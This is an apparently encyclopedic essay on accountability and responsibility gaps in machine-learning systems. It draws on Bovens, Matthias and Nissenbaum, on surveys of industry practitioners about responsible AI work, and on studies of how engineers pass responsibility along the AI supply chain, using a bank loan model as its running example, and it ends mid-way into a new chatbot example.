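# Trust and accountability gaps in machine-learning systems: why practitioners doubt the ethics of their own field, and who answers when models fail

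## What it means to answer for a machine-learning system

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer derives a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. The resulting program, called a model, takes in facts about a new case and returns a prediction or a decision. Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use models in matters that are very important to the people concerned, and some of the decisions are wrong. Accountability concerns who has to explain such a failure, to whom, and what they stand to lose. People both inside and outside the field worry about this. Practitioners (anyone who builds, tests, manages, audits or runs machine-learning systems for a living) often report that ethical work comes second to shipping, and that nobody clearly answers for a model's failures.

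Many parties can be involved when a bank uses a model to decide on loans. A data supplier sells records of past borrowers and whether they repaid. A model developer, the organisation that builds the model, trains it on those records to score each new applicant's risk of default. An integrator, a software firm, connects the model to the bank's application form and customer files. The organisations that contribute data, models, tools and integration make up the AI supply chain. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and it chooses the score below which it rejects applicants. A loan officer is the operator, the individual who runs the system day to day. The officer reads the score and tells the applicant the decision, and is the only one of these parties the applicant meets.

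Suppose the bank refuses an applicant who would have repaid the loan in full. The bank will probably never find out, because it can observe repayment only on loans it makes. The applicant cannot easily correct the mistake either. A 2023 post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association) points out that a computer can process only the sorts of data it has inputs for. If her poor record comes from a year spent nursing a parent, and the form has no box for that, her explanation never reaches the model. She could complain to the loan officer, who did not build the model, to the bank, which bought it, or to the developer, which does not know her.

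### Accountability and its neighbours

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that the word "accountability" had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrower definition, in which an actor (a person or an organisation) must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European institutions in mind, with parliaments, courts, audit offices and journalists as forums. For a bank, the forums are a financial regulator, the courts and the press.

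The bank first tells the regulator what its model does and how well it has performed. The regulator then questions the bank, asking for example why it chose this cutoff score or why it did not test the model separately on self-employed applicants. Finally, the regulator reaches a judgment and may fine the bank or order a change. It does not have to impose a penalty, but Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the bank is only providing information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because "sanctions" would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still get people redress. Transparency alone fails this test, because a bank that publishes a web page about its model is not addressing anyone in particular who can make it reply.

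Moral responsibility differs from accountability. On the usual view, a person is morally responsible for a harm when it would be fair to blame them for it, which depends on what they did, what they knew and what else they could have done. An engineer who quietly drops a failed test is to blame even if nobody ever asks about it, but a bank's chief executive may have to answer to the regulator for a model she has never seen. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, allow for such cases, since a person may have to answer because of their rank, wealth or ability to explain. They still want the two ideas to overlap, so that people who cause harm through faulty conduct are nearly always among those who must answer, and the people harmed are among those entitled to ask.

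Liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm, is one form that consequences can take. The bank could pay the applicant a settlement without explaining anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often conflate responsibility with liability, and fixating on who must pay overlooks much of what makes responsibility useful.

Finally, trust is an attitude. The loan officer may trust the scores because they have matched repayments for years, which is confidence in the model's accuracy. Ethical trust is confidence that the developer and the bank built and run the system with due regard for the people it affects. The officer could have the first kind of trust without the second, since a model might predict default very well by using postcodes that stand in for ethnicity, or purchases that applicants didn't know were recorded. Customers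 may also trust a bank with a reputation for kindness even where no forum could make it explain its conduct.

### What changes when software learns

In ordinary software, a programmer specifies the behaviour statement by statement. According to Andreas Matthias in *The responsibility gap* (2004), anyone competent can therefore inspect the program, find the faulty statement and replace it, so every error is the programmer's error. If the bank had used a hand-written rule with a minimum income, and someone had typed an extra zero, the bank could find the faulty line and probably identify who wrote it.

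The loan model has no such line. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the model's outputs for past borrowers come close to what those borrowers did. Nobody writes the weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why this applicant scored badly. Matthias argues that people can find out what a neural network (a model made of many simple weighted units) has learned only by giving it test cases and observing its outputs.

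The model's behaviour also depends on its data. If loan officers in the past turned away good customers from one district, a model trained on their decisions will tend to do the same. The order of the training examples can matter too. Cooper and colleagues cite work on tumour detection in which models trained on the same data in different orders varied surprisingly in performance. An unchanged model can also go wrong when conditions change, as when a recession alters who defaults. Engineers call this kind of change distribution shift.

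Developers expect even a working model to make some errors. They report its accuracy as a proportion, and most would be suspicious of a perfect score, because it usually means the model has fitted its training examples too closely and will do badly on new ones. So the bank's refusal can be a mistake even when nothing has malfunctioned.

### Four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems in 1996, when programmers still wrote most software by hand. She is a co-author of Cooper's 2022 paper, which restates the barriers for machine learning.

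The problem of many hands is that when many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to find anyone answerable for it. Nissenbaum saw it in companies where no one person makes all the decisions, in programs that depend on other programs, and in the hardware they run on. Machine learning involves still more people. Some define the problem and choose the data, others pick a type of model, others train many versions and keep the one that scores best on some measure, and others monitor it after release. Any of them may start from a model that another company trained, which also took many people to build. In the loan case, the supplier may have sold stale records, the developer may have counted one late payment as a default, the integrator may have read a blank income box as zero, and the bank may have set its cutoff too high. Each can say, perhaps truthfully, that its own part would have done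 no harm alone. It can also be unclear who is owed an answer. If the model errs more often on self-employed applicants, all of those applicants face the extra risk, though only some lose a loan because of it.

Bugs become a barrier to accountability when people treat them as inevitable. Cooper and colleagues concede that this excuse is more plausible for machine learning than it was in 1996, because some error is inherent in statistical methods. They imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. If the loan model had the same expected accuracy, its developer should expect about 600 wrong decisions in 10,000 applications, and could dismiss the applicant's case as one of them. But people decided that 94 per cent was accurate enough for release, and people decided what, if anything, to do for those the model got wrong. If accuracy later falls well below the promised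 figure, calling the errors bugs can also hide a failure to monitor the model.

The computer serves as a scapegoat when a loan officer tells an applicant that the system turned her down. Nissenbaum likened this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helps cause the harm but has no intentions. Cooper and colleagues describe a subtler version in which people blame the mathematics. After journalists at ProPublica reported bias in a risk-assessment tool used in criminal justice, its maker, Northpointe, replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to a measure by which the tool showed no bias. A determined developer can also switch between excuses, telling the applicant that the model is performing within its expected error rate and, if she objects, that her case was a bug, or the other way around.

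Ownership without liability is the most straightforward of the barriers. The loan model's developer can turn away an outside auditor because the model is a trade secret, while the licence disclaims liability for any damage the model does. Cooper and colleagues add that makers of physical systems sometimes shift the blame to the human user. Some people worry that this happened to the supervisor of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

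This argument rests on concepts and largely hypothetical cases, so it shows how organisations could avoid answering but not how often they do. One good historical example supports Cooper and colleagues' claim that the barriers can be lowered. Many computer scientists traced discriminatory outputs to skewed training data, built methods to correct for it, and came to expect such corrections of one another, when they could have dismissed the outputs as bugs or as a property of the mathematics. For harms with many contributors, Cooper and colleagues also favour strict liability, under which whoever is best placed to prevent a harm pays for it without proof of fault. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful, and argue in *No One to Blame* that some arrangements make accountability unachievable regardless of effort.

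### The argument for a responsibility gap

Nissenbaum's barriers make it hard to identify people who may well be to blame. Matthias makes the stronger claim that for some harms nobody is to blame.

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person had control: they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.
2. With ordinary machines, somebody has that control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who uses it accordingly takes over both control and responsibility. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer answers.
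3. A learning machine outruns its specification. Its behaviour comes from training and, where it goes on learning in use, from surroundings that its maker cannot foresee. Mistakes along the way are part of how it learns.
4. Operators cannot make up for the loss. The machine may work too fast for them, or have information they lack, or run in places where no expert is available.
5. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler programs cannot do what they do.
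6. So there is a growing class of harms for which nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible.

Matthias illustrates the second premise with a candle. Someone who burns down a house with a properly working candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. He illustrates the third with a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, badly damaging a business deal. The lift's maker might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but could not have foreseen that half hour. Matthias adds that a statistical assurance about lifts in general does not settle who is responsible for this one. The same is true of a loan model that performs well on average.

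The loan model fits the argument less well in other respects. If its weights stay fixed between rounds of training, the developer can test the exact version the bank will run, which it could not do with a lift that keeps learning. The fifth premise is even weaker here, because banks lent money before machine learning and could do so again, at some cost. But the argument doesn't need that premise to show that a gap exists, only to rule out avoiding the gap by giving up the model.

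### Replies

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts those who have replied into people who doubt that such gaps exist, people who accept that they exist without much concern, and people who accept that they exist and worry. Tigard gives the flattest denial in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He rejects the assumption, shared by those who want a moratorium on autonomous systems and those who hope to bridge the gap, that the technology has opened one. On Tigard's view, if Matthias is right about how the machines work, he must be wrong about what responsibility requires.

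In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener rejects the premise that responsibility requires control. By responsibility Kiener means answerability, which is being someone others can properly ask for reasons. People are answerable for a harm if they caused it, or helped to cause it, while under a duty to guard against harms of that kind. The central case comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams: a lorry driver, careful and blameless, runs over a child. Nobody should punish the driver, but he would wrong the family if he dismissed the death as bad luck, because they are entitled to hear from him what happened. By this test, if the supplier, developer, integrator and bank in the loan case each had a duty to guard against wrongful refusals, and each helped to cause this one, each owes the applicant an answer, however small its part.

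Kiener closes the gap in explanation but leaves the gap in blame roughly where it was. Matthias could object that this changes the subject from blame to explanation, but the objection only partly holds, because Matthias's own definition counts a person as responsible if she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or if others may rightly resent or praise her. Answerability also falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense, since a developer who shows that it took due care may face no further consequences. Kiener grants that having many responsible parties is hard to deal with in practice. For example, if four firms all owe an applicant an answer, each can send the applicant to the next.

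*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses another reply, by Simpson and Müller, who accept that nobody may be to blame for some failures but deny that this is a moral problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates that. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the hard part is deciding what counts as reasonable for systems like these, and that it would be unwise to leave the decision to engineers. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have been moving away from relying exclusively on the profession's opinion.

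They disagree with Matthias about the third premise and what follows from it. They argue that bureaucracies and corporations already produced gaps in blame before machines could learn, and that opaque models make the problem worse. They also argue that a manager who releases a system knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour has made a choice for which others can blame her. They are less sure about blaming the technologists, who have less say in such decisions. Matthias had partly anticipated this argument, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings, but set the point aside, partly because there might have been no safer lift to sell, which would be a hard argument for a bank to make about loans.

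Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think that Matthias saw only one of four gaps, the gap in culpability, where everyone involved has a legitimate excuse and so nobody can fairly be blamed. A gap in moral accountability opens when people can no longer explain their own decisions to one another, as when the loan officer has no idea why the score was low. A gap in public accountability, which would not affect a private bank, opens when officials hand decisions to technical staff or private contractors whose work the public cannot examine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite contractors for American states who could not or would not explain failures in the systems that allocated welfare benefits.

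The last gap is in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. It arises when people who design, manage or use a system do not recognise this duty, or recognise it but lack the ability or motivation to act on it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public by making life more comfortable, and that limiting their effects on privacy or well-being is not her job. They think better liability rules would not be enough to change her conduct, because courts need provable harm and a company can take risks for years without causing any.

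## What practitioners report about ethics in their own work

Since 2019, researchers have gathered evidence on the gap in active responsibility that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, mostly by asking practitioners about responsible AI work. This term covers whatever an organisation does to make its AI systems fair, safe, explainable and accountable. In the early studies, many practitioners had never thought of this work as relevant to their jobs. Practitioners in recent studies usually do see it as relevant, but they often say they lack the time, training or authority to do it properly.

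### The evidence from 161 studies

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 of these studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They started from 45 papers they already knew, then ran keyword searches in the main computer-science databases and in broader ones such as PubMed and Web of Science. In the broader databases, they often stopped at the first 300 results because there were too many to go through. They then followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers. They included peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that reported evidence from people who work on AI in industry. They excluded papers that only tested a tool and studies that covered only public-sector developers, academics or end users.

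Most of the researchers relied on interviews, which they used in 106 papers, with 27 participants on average. They used surveys in 28 papers and workshops, typically with a dozen people, in 26. They observed practitioners at work in only three papers and ran controlled experiments in only two. Researchers can learn from interviews why a team skipped a fairness test, but they can't determine from 27 people how often teams across the industry skip them. The two experiments also provide little evidence about whether more staff or better tools would change what companies release.

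Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies that qualified for the review, so they were partly reviewing their own work. They seem unlikely to have been lenient toward Microsoft, since much of what they report is unflattering to large technology companies.

### A job that people now recognise

Deng and colleagues distinguish awareness (knowing that responsible AI matters to one's organisation) from knowledge (having the skills to act on it) and attitude (how much people value it when it competes with speed or accuracy). Awareness has clearly risen. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work until a researcher asked. Some participants in a 2021 study by Rakova and colleagues believed their work raised no such issues. In a 2019 paper based on interviews and surveys of staff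 at ten major companies, Holstein and colleagues found that teams tended to look into bias after outsiders had reported it. The same year, Metcalf and colleagues described practitioners whose employers had told them to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities".

By 2024, Oldfield and colleagues had compared their own survey with Holstein's and found that a larger share of their respondents considered fairness an important concern in modelling. The two surveys recruited different people in different ways, which could account for some of the increase.

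Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue, whether or not they had much experience of it themselves. A change in who took part therefore cannot explain this result. But the sample is small, and the first interview may have made these practitioners more attentive to AI ethics than their colleagues were.

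Ethics work has also become a profession. Early studies describe lone advocates who found a bias by accident or raised it in casual conversation with colleagues. Studies since 2023 have found AI ethics specialists, policy analysts and engineers in dedicated posts, as well as steering committees and standard testing procedures. Voria and colleagues found that fairness testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially those whose employers helped them learn the tools. Some teams keep internal databases of user-reported failures.

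### Why the work still comes second

Deng and colleagues found reports in more than 120 of the 161 papers that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. A few frustrated interviewees may be enough for a paper to be counted, so the figure doesn't show that three quarters of practitioners feel this way. It does show that researchers hear the complaint regularly, from Holstein and colleagues in 2019 to Bennett and colleagues in 2025, and it has evidently persisted despite dedicated posts and committees.

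Practitioners' most concrete complaint is a lack of time. People who check a system for bias usually have to work to the product team's schedule. Participants in studies by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025) said that unreasonable deadlines limited them to surface-level checks when they could have done a deeper analysis. Staffing makes this worse, because companies tend to put their software engineers and data scientists on the core model first, and even senior people in responsible AI often spend their hiring budget on product development. The remaining specialists take on tasks outside their formal roles, which many studies link to burnout.

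Small companies face more difficulty in most respects. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people at start-ups, non-technology companies and a city government, because earlier researchers had drawn mostly on large technology companies and universities. They asked about training the same kind of model several times on the same data. Each version can have different defects, so companies with enough money train several and release the best. Only one interviewee's company, the one most like a large technology firm, did this. A director at a pet-care start-up, whose data consisted mostly of dog videos, could not afford to train more than one. Errors in that model are unlikely to cause serious harm, but another of the start-ups, with fewer than 15 employees, worked on healthcare diagnostics.

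Practitioners run short of time partly because of when their companies decide to launch. According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners frequently meet resistance from leadership when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a release. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) cites Rakova and colleagues, who attribute this resistance to misaligned incentives inside companies. If a product manager's bonus depends on the launch date, a three-week fairness test puts that bonus at risk, while the people the test would protect are strangers who will never know about it. In healthcare, Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues found that clinicians and other outside experts worried that speed to market conflicted with standards of patient care.

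Practitioners who want support for responsible AI mostly avoid talking about ethics. They tell their managers that it protects the company's reputation, that customers are asking for it, or that a regulator will. Each of these arguments can work. Teams in two recent studies got support for explainability once they could show that customers wanted it, and several researchers describe regulation as a powerful way to persuade companies, even before it takes effect. But companies then do this work only as far as the business case supports it. Hadley and colleagues (2024) describe companies that adopt ethical practices only where these suit their business incentives.

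Many of the people assigned to the work do not know how to do it, so money alone would not solve the problem. Deng and colleagues give the same figure, more than 120 papers, for reports of insufficient expertise and training. In several interview studies, practitioners could not explain the difference between common measures of fairness, such as disparate impact and equal opportunity. Disparate impact compares how often each group gets the good outcome, while equal opportunity compares only the people in each group who merit it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 80 of the men and 50 of the women would repay. A model approves 64 of those 80 men, 40 of those 50 women and nobody else. It passes a test of equal opportunity because it approves 80 per cent of the good borrowers of each sex. But it approves 64 per cent of all the men and only 40 per cent of all the women, which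 a test for disparate impact would flag.

Someone who does not understand this can do real damage with a fairness toolkit, a software package that computes such measures automatically. Balayn and colleagues (2023) saw this confusion lead many practitioners to apply every measure in the toolkit and then try to justify the model with the ones they had picked. Deng and colleagues (2022) saw participants try to remove bias by deleting or ignoring the column that recorded a person's sex. That rarely works, since occupation or shopping habits can stand in for sex, and a team without the column can no longer check how its model treats women. Kaur and colleagues (2020) saw data scientists put too much trust in charts meant to explain a model and, as a result, dismiss justified suspicions.

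The tools are often a poor match for the work. Holstein and colleagues had noticed by 2019 that academics concentrated on correcting biased models, while practitioners were more concerned with collecting better data. Toolkits still concentrate on a finished model's predictions and offer little help with choosing data or defining the problem. Bughin (2024) surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe and found that organisations also struggled to apply published guidelines, which did not correspond to any particular stage of development. The need for better-fitting tools is among the best-documented findings in the field, reported in more than 100 papers, but only 19 of the 161 proposed a tool for a specific application, industry or stage. Generative AI has made the problem harder. A loan model has two possible outputs and a known list of applicants, whereas a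 chatbot can write almost anything to almost anyone, and practitioners struggle to define a fair output.

Some practitioners doubt the work even when they have time for it. They fear that their company's procedures, including documentation, are becoming box-ticking exercises. Deng and colleagues base this partly on Vaast's interviews, so some of the people who noticed companies taking ethics more seriously also feared that the result was bureaucracy. Deng and colleagues compare responsible AI to personnel departments in the United States, whose work became a profession in response to anti-discrimination law. Lauren Edelman showed that these departments' procedures could satisfy the courts without changing how employers treated people.

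The people who find a problem often cannot stop a release. Baldwin and colleagues cite a 2025 study of software developers by Olson and colleagues, in which participants from marginalised groups reported ethical concerns more often than others did, and a quarter of them did not feel empowered to intervene. Rakova and colleagues found that decision-making at large technology companies responded mainly to outside pressure, so an employee's well-founded concern can go unaddressed until a journalist reports it. Employees could in principle take such concerns to a review board, but these boards are rare, and Hadley and colleagues found that existing ones often lacked clear authority.

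Hopkins and Booth found that individual contributors at smaller organisations generally had more power to make decisions, but less money and less developed methods for assessing bias. An engineer at a start-up may be able to halt a release but lack the means to find the problem that would justify it, whereas a specialist at a large company is more likely to find the problem but may then need to persuade someone else to act.

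### What different roles know

Interviewers have spoken mostly to machine-learning engineers, designers and responsible AI specialists. Baldwin and colleagues surveyed a broader group in August and September 2024. Their 414 respondents, in 43 countries, included managers, requirements analysts (who decide what a system has to do), developers, testers, and security and privacy staff.

Managers and requirements analysts were more familiar than average with most AI ethics principles, such as fairness and transparency. They were also more likely to write ethical guidelines into the development process, and they often led risk assessments. Developers described more technical measures, such as examining a model's outputs and adding more representative training data. Testers looked for problems affecting vulnerable users and compared performance across populations, while security and privacy staff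 mostly kept to traditional measures like encryption and access control. Both groups were less familiar than other participants with most of the principles, apart from data protection and privacy.

If these answers are accurate, the managers who write the guidelines know the principles of AI ethics best, and some of the last people to examine a system before its release know them least. A tester who is very good at finding crashes may not think to check whether a model turns down carers more often than other applicants, unless she has received a manager's guideline in a form she can test. In the interview studies, product managers and compliance staff describe the same difficulty, saying they felt unprepared to turn general goals into instructions that engineers could follow.

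Deng and colleagues report consistently higher awareness among European practitioners, who often credit the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Baldwin and colleagues, however, found that Europeans were less familiar than North Americans with most ethical principles and government initiatives, except for data protection, the right to privacy and the EU's AI Act. European law may have made practitioners more knowledgeable only about the matters it regulates.

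Baldwin and colleagues recruited many of their participants through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and the rest through forums such as Reddit and LinkedIn. Prolific could not select people by job, so the researchers selected those in software-related industries who used AI tools at least once a week. Some participants therefore used AI but had no direct part in building it. People can also overestimate how familiar they are with a principle, perhaps especially managers, whose job includes talking about principles.

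### Who would answer for a failure

Most of this research concerns organisations that build AI. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people in IT audit, security, privacy and governance, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields about organisations that use it. When asked who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error in their organisation, 28 per cent named the board or executives, 18 per cent the chief information officer or chief technology officer, and 13 per cent the chief information security officer. One in five did not know.

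Respondents work for different organisations, which may have assigned the responsibility differently but quite clearly, so the spread of answers is not necessarily alarming. The 20 per cent who did not know are more concerning, because an organisation would normally expect these people to know. The board's place at the top of the list is not very reassuring either, since only 38 per cent of respondents in ISACA's *2026 AI Pulse Poll* (2026) were confident that their board understood the risks of AI.

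Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires the person responsible for a risk to explain what happened. In ISACA's survey, 43 per cent of respondents were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators, while 27 per cent had little or no confidence. Fifty-six per cent did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident. Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, reported that 71 per cent of organisations had never run an exercise in responding to an AI incident.

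Day-to-day supervision is also patchy. In ISACA's survey, 36 per cent of respondents said that people approve most AI-generated actions before they take effect, 11 per cent said that people step in only when something alerts them, and 20 per cent did not know what oversight there was. ISACA sells courses and credentials in AI audit, security and risk, so it has a commercial interest in finding organisations unprepared. The wording of its questions therefore deserves scrutiny, though the respondents who answered "don't know" had no obvious motive to exaggerate.

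### Confidence in the output

Much larger surveys ask software developers whether they trust AI, and journalists often quote them as evidence of distrust in the field. More than 30,000 people took part in the *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Of these, 14,304 answered a question about how much they trust the output of AI tools in their work. The most common answer, at 48 per cent, was that they trust it when they can easily verify it. About 16 per cent trust it for many tasks but not for important decisions, and about another 16 per cent trust it only for low-risk tasks. About 12 per cent do not trust it for most tasks, and just under 7 per cent trust it even for important work decisions.

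Stack Overflow counts everyone who expressed some degree of trust to reach 87 per cent, which it calls a huge increase from 31 per cent the year before. Most of the increase probably comes from a change in the survey's wording. The 2025 survey asked how far people trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, and ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 46 per cent distrusted it and 33 per cent trusted it. A developer who checks every line an AI tool writes could reasonably have ticked "distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing her mind.

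The respondents answered both questions as users of coding tools who were worried about whether the code would work, so neither question measures ethical trust. A developer may rely on an assistant every day while objecting strongly to how its maker gathered the training data, or may think the maker entirely honourable but still check each line because the tool sometimes uses functions that do not exist. Developers can also check accuracy by running the code. A loan officer has no comparable test for whether a model's developer considered applicants who had left work to nurse a parent.

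### Do practitioners distrust their own field?

Despite this evidence, hardly anyone has asked practitioners directly about ethical trust. Deng and colleagues organise their findings by practices and obstacles, but facing obstacles is different from distrusting the work. A fairness specialist can complain that her team is too small and still believe it caught the problems that mattered, while a colleague with all the staff he wants might distrust the product because he thinks nobody should build it.

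Only 11 per cent of respondents to ISACA's 2026 poll strongly agreed that organisations pay sufficient attention to ethical standards in implementing AI (*Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026). That figure leaves out everyone who agreed less strongly, and the statement was about organisations in general, so a respondent could reject it and still think well of her own employer. In an earlier ISACA poll, which Infosecurity Magazine's *RSAC* covered, 34 per cent believed that organisations were paying sufficient attention. The two figures do not show that opinion has worsened, because the newer one includes only strong agreement. Still, about two thirds of respondents in the earlier poll did not agree even mildly.

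Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked about trust most directly. They surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences about which institutions they trusted to shape AI in the public interest. Respondents placed high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries. These answers do not support a claim of general disillusionment, since respondents had low trust in only some companies. However, the survey is several years old, and people who publish papers may see less of product launches than the staff who work on them under deadline.

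The premise that practitioners doubt the ethics of their own field therefore needs narrowing. Many research teams, using several methods over six years, have found that practitioners widely report ethical work coming second to other priorities. Practitioners' comments about ticking boxes imply that some doubt their employer's sincerity. None of these figures show how many practitioners distrust the systems they build.

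How participants were recruited adds to the uncertainty. People who volunteer for an hour's interview about AI ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and may be quicker to notice when a company neglects it. Refusals can also bias a sample. Several companies turned Hopkins and Booth down, saying they did not do machine learning, although some of them advertised it on their websites. Companies that use models without thinking of themselves as doing so are likely to be missing from this literature, and they may well have thought less about the consequences. Respondents to Stack Overflow's survey also choose to answer, as Our World in Data notes, and are not a random sample of developers.

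Nearly all of the evidence is also self-reported. Practitioners might exaggerate obstacles to excuse something they failed to do, or play them down to protect their employers. Favorable reports are no more reliable than unfavorable ones, because researchers rarely watched the developers who say they habitually test for fairness. Observing practitioners inside a company for months would help a great deal, but companies seldom allow it.

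Most participants came from Western countries, and only nine of the 161 papers included anyone from Asia, which may affect the main finding. In 2023, Di compared Chinese and American practitioners and found that the Americans worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while the Chinese practitioners were more optimistic and expected AI to narrow income gaps between regions. Several other studies of Asian practitioners describe similar enthusiasm for technical progress. A global sample might therefore show less doubt, but that would not mean the systems were safer.

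Most of the studies also concern predictive models such as the one in the loan example. Deng and colleagues call for research on the companies that build the most advanced generative models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Staff there may face more pressure to release quickly than anyone interviewed so far. Other companies also build products with these models, and the staff who developed the models may never see the people who use those products.

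## How developers pass responsibility along the supply chain

So many organisations contribute to an AI supply chain that an engineer who worries about harm can usually think of someone else who seems better placed to prevent it. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers about where they thought their responsibility ended. The participants, all but one of them men, worked in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They included staff of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, as well as university researchers and contributors to open-source projects.

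The participants consistently accepted that AI can do harm, but they thought dealing with the harm was someone else's job, almost always someone outside their own team.

### Harm as another team's problem

Widder and Nafus trace this attitude largely to modularity, which means splitting a large program into self-contained parts. A programmer who uses a part has to know what goes in and what comes out, but not how it works inside. Someone adding a map to a delivery app, for example, sends an address to a mapping service and gets back a picture without reading the service's code. Modularity has been normal practice since the 1970s, and it lets many people work on one program at once. But the habit of not looking inside other people's code can easily lead engineers to ignore how their own code is used.

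A university researcher near the top of the chain had developed a general method for optimising machine-learning models. When the interviewer asked about worrying uses, he could think only of ways people might abuse any machine learning. An engineer in the middle of the chain built machine-translation demonstrations from open-source components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework because it was open source, although he could have checked it or picked a different one. He also did not test the translations for bias, because he expected the next engineer to know about that. He placed final responsibility on the client who would run the finished service.

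Participants believed that they had more control over the effects of their software when they worked closer to a particular use. This is reasonable, since researchers cannot know who will apply their methods. The belief would place responsibility on the people nearest the user, but they passed it on too. The technical lead of a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the users, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

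This gets worse as a company gains clients. One participant knew all the current clients of his company's framework but expected to lose track of them once there were 10,000.

Some engineers did act, which suggests they had more control than their colleagues assumed. One team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn face detection (finding a face in a picture) into face recognition (working out whose it is). A determined person could still have trained a recognition model, but with more work. On another team, an engineer watched footage from a client who wanted to track garment workers' movements. She saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and worried the software would record their breaks as idleness. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person who looked at the footage.

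Widder and Nafus recruited partly through their own contacts, so their sample cannot show how common these attitudes are. They also finished the study before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and far fewer companies were building on other companies' models at the time.

### Orders from above

Practitioners also pass responsibility up to the people who give them instructions, so modularity cannot be the whole explanation. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from companies, the public sector and universities. Most of them saw themselves as carrying out decisions that the law, their employer or a client had already made. One said that an organisation using data first asks whether something is legal, and that whether it is ethical is "nice to think about". Another praised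 their employer as highly ethical but could not remember what its motto stood for. A third, who advised clients, refused to break the law for them but otherwise left the decision to them.

These practitioners did keep some responsibility for themselves, because their clients could not make the technical choices. One said that accountability never came up in meetings with clients, who did not understand the algorithms well enough to ask. Clients therefore had authority over work that the practitioners understood better. One participant described how, when a team is told only to maximise profit, its software can place the company's adverts on a neo-Nazi site because visitors there click on them. Nobody had wanted this, but the instruction did not rule it out. Once a system was in use, practitioners assigned part of the responsibility to its users and part to the machine itself, which they said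 could develop in ways they had not foreseen. Matthias would accept their point about the machine, but it does not excuse telling a team only to maximise profit.

Later interviews suggest that the habit has lasted. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports on 57 interviews with AI professionals, held in 2021 and 2023, in which they most often blamed the data for harmful effects. One described systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with nobody fully accountable for the whole. Some developers objected to blaming the data, and one said that his peers could not simply close their eyes and blame what went in. Samuel, Chubb and Derrick found a similar attitude among 18 university researchers who used AI to study population health in Britain and Canada. These researchers separated the ethics of their research from its effects on society.

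### A chain from data to deployer

Nobody has a complete list of who supplies whom. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started with 36 developers of large models and used automated searches to collect over 13,000 public documents. They found relationships among about 9,700 organisations, though more than half of these appear only once or twice. The map leaves out private deals and is most detailed around the large developers. The supply chain is also more like a network, because a company can be both another's supplier and its customer, and user data often goes back to the developer.

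Suppose the bank in the loan example puts an assistant on its website, and a customer who has left work to care for a parent asks whether she can pause her repayments.

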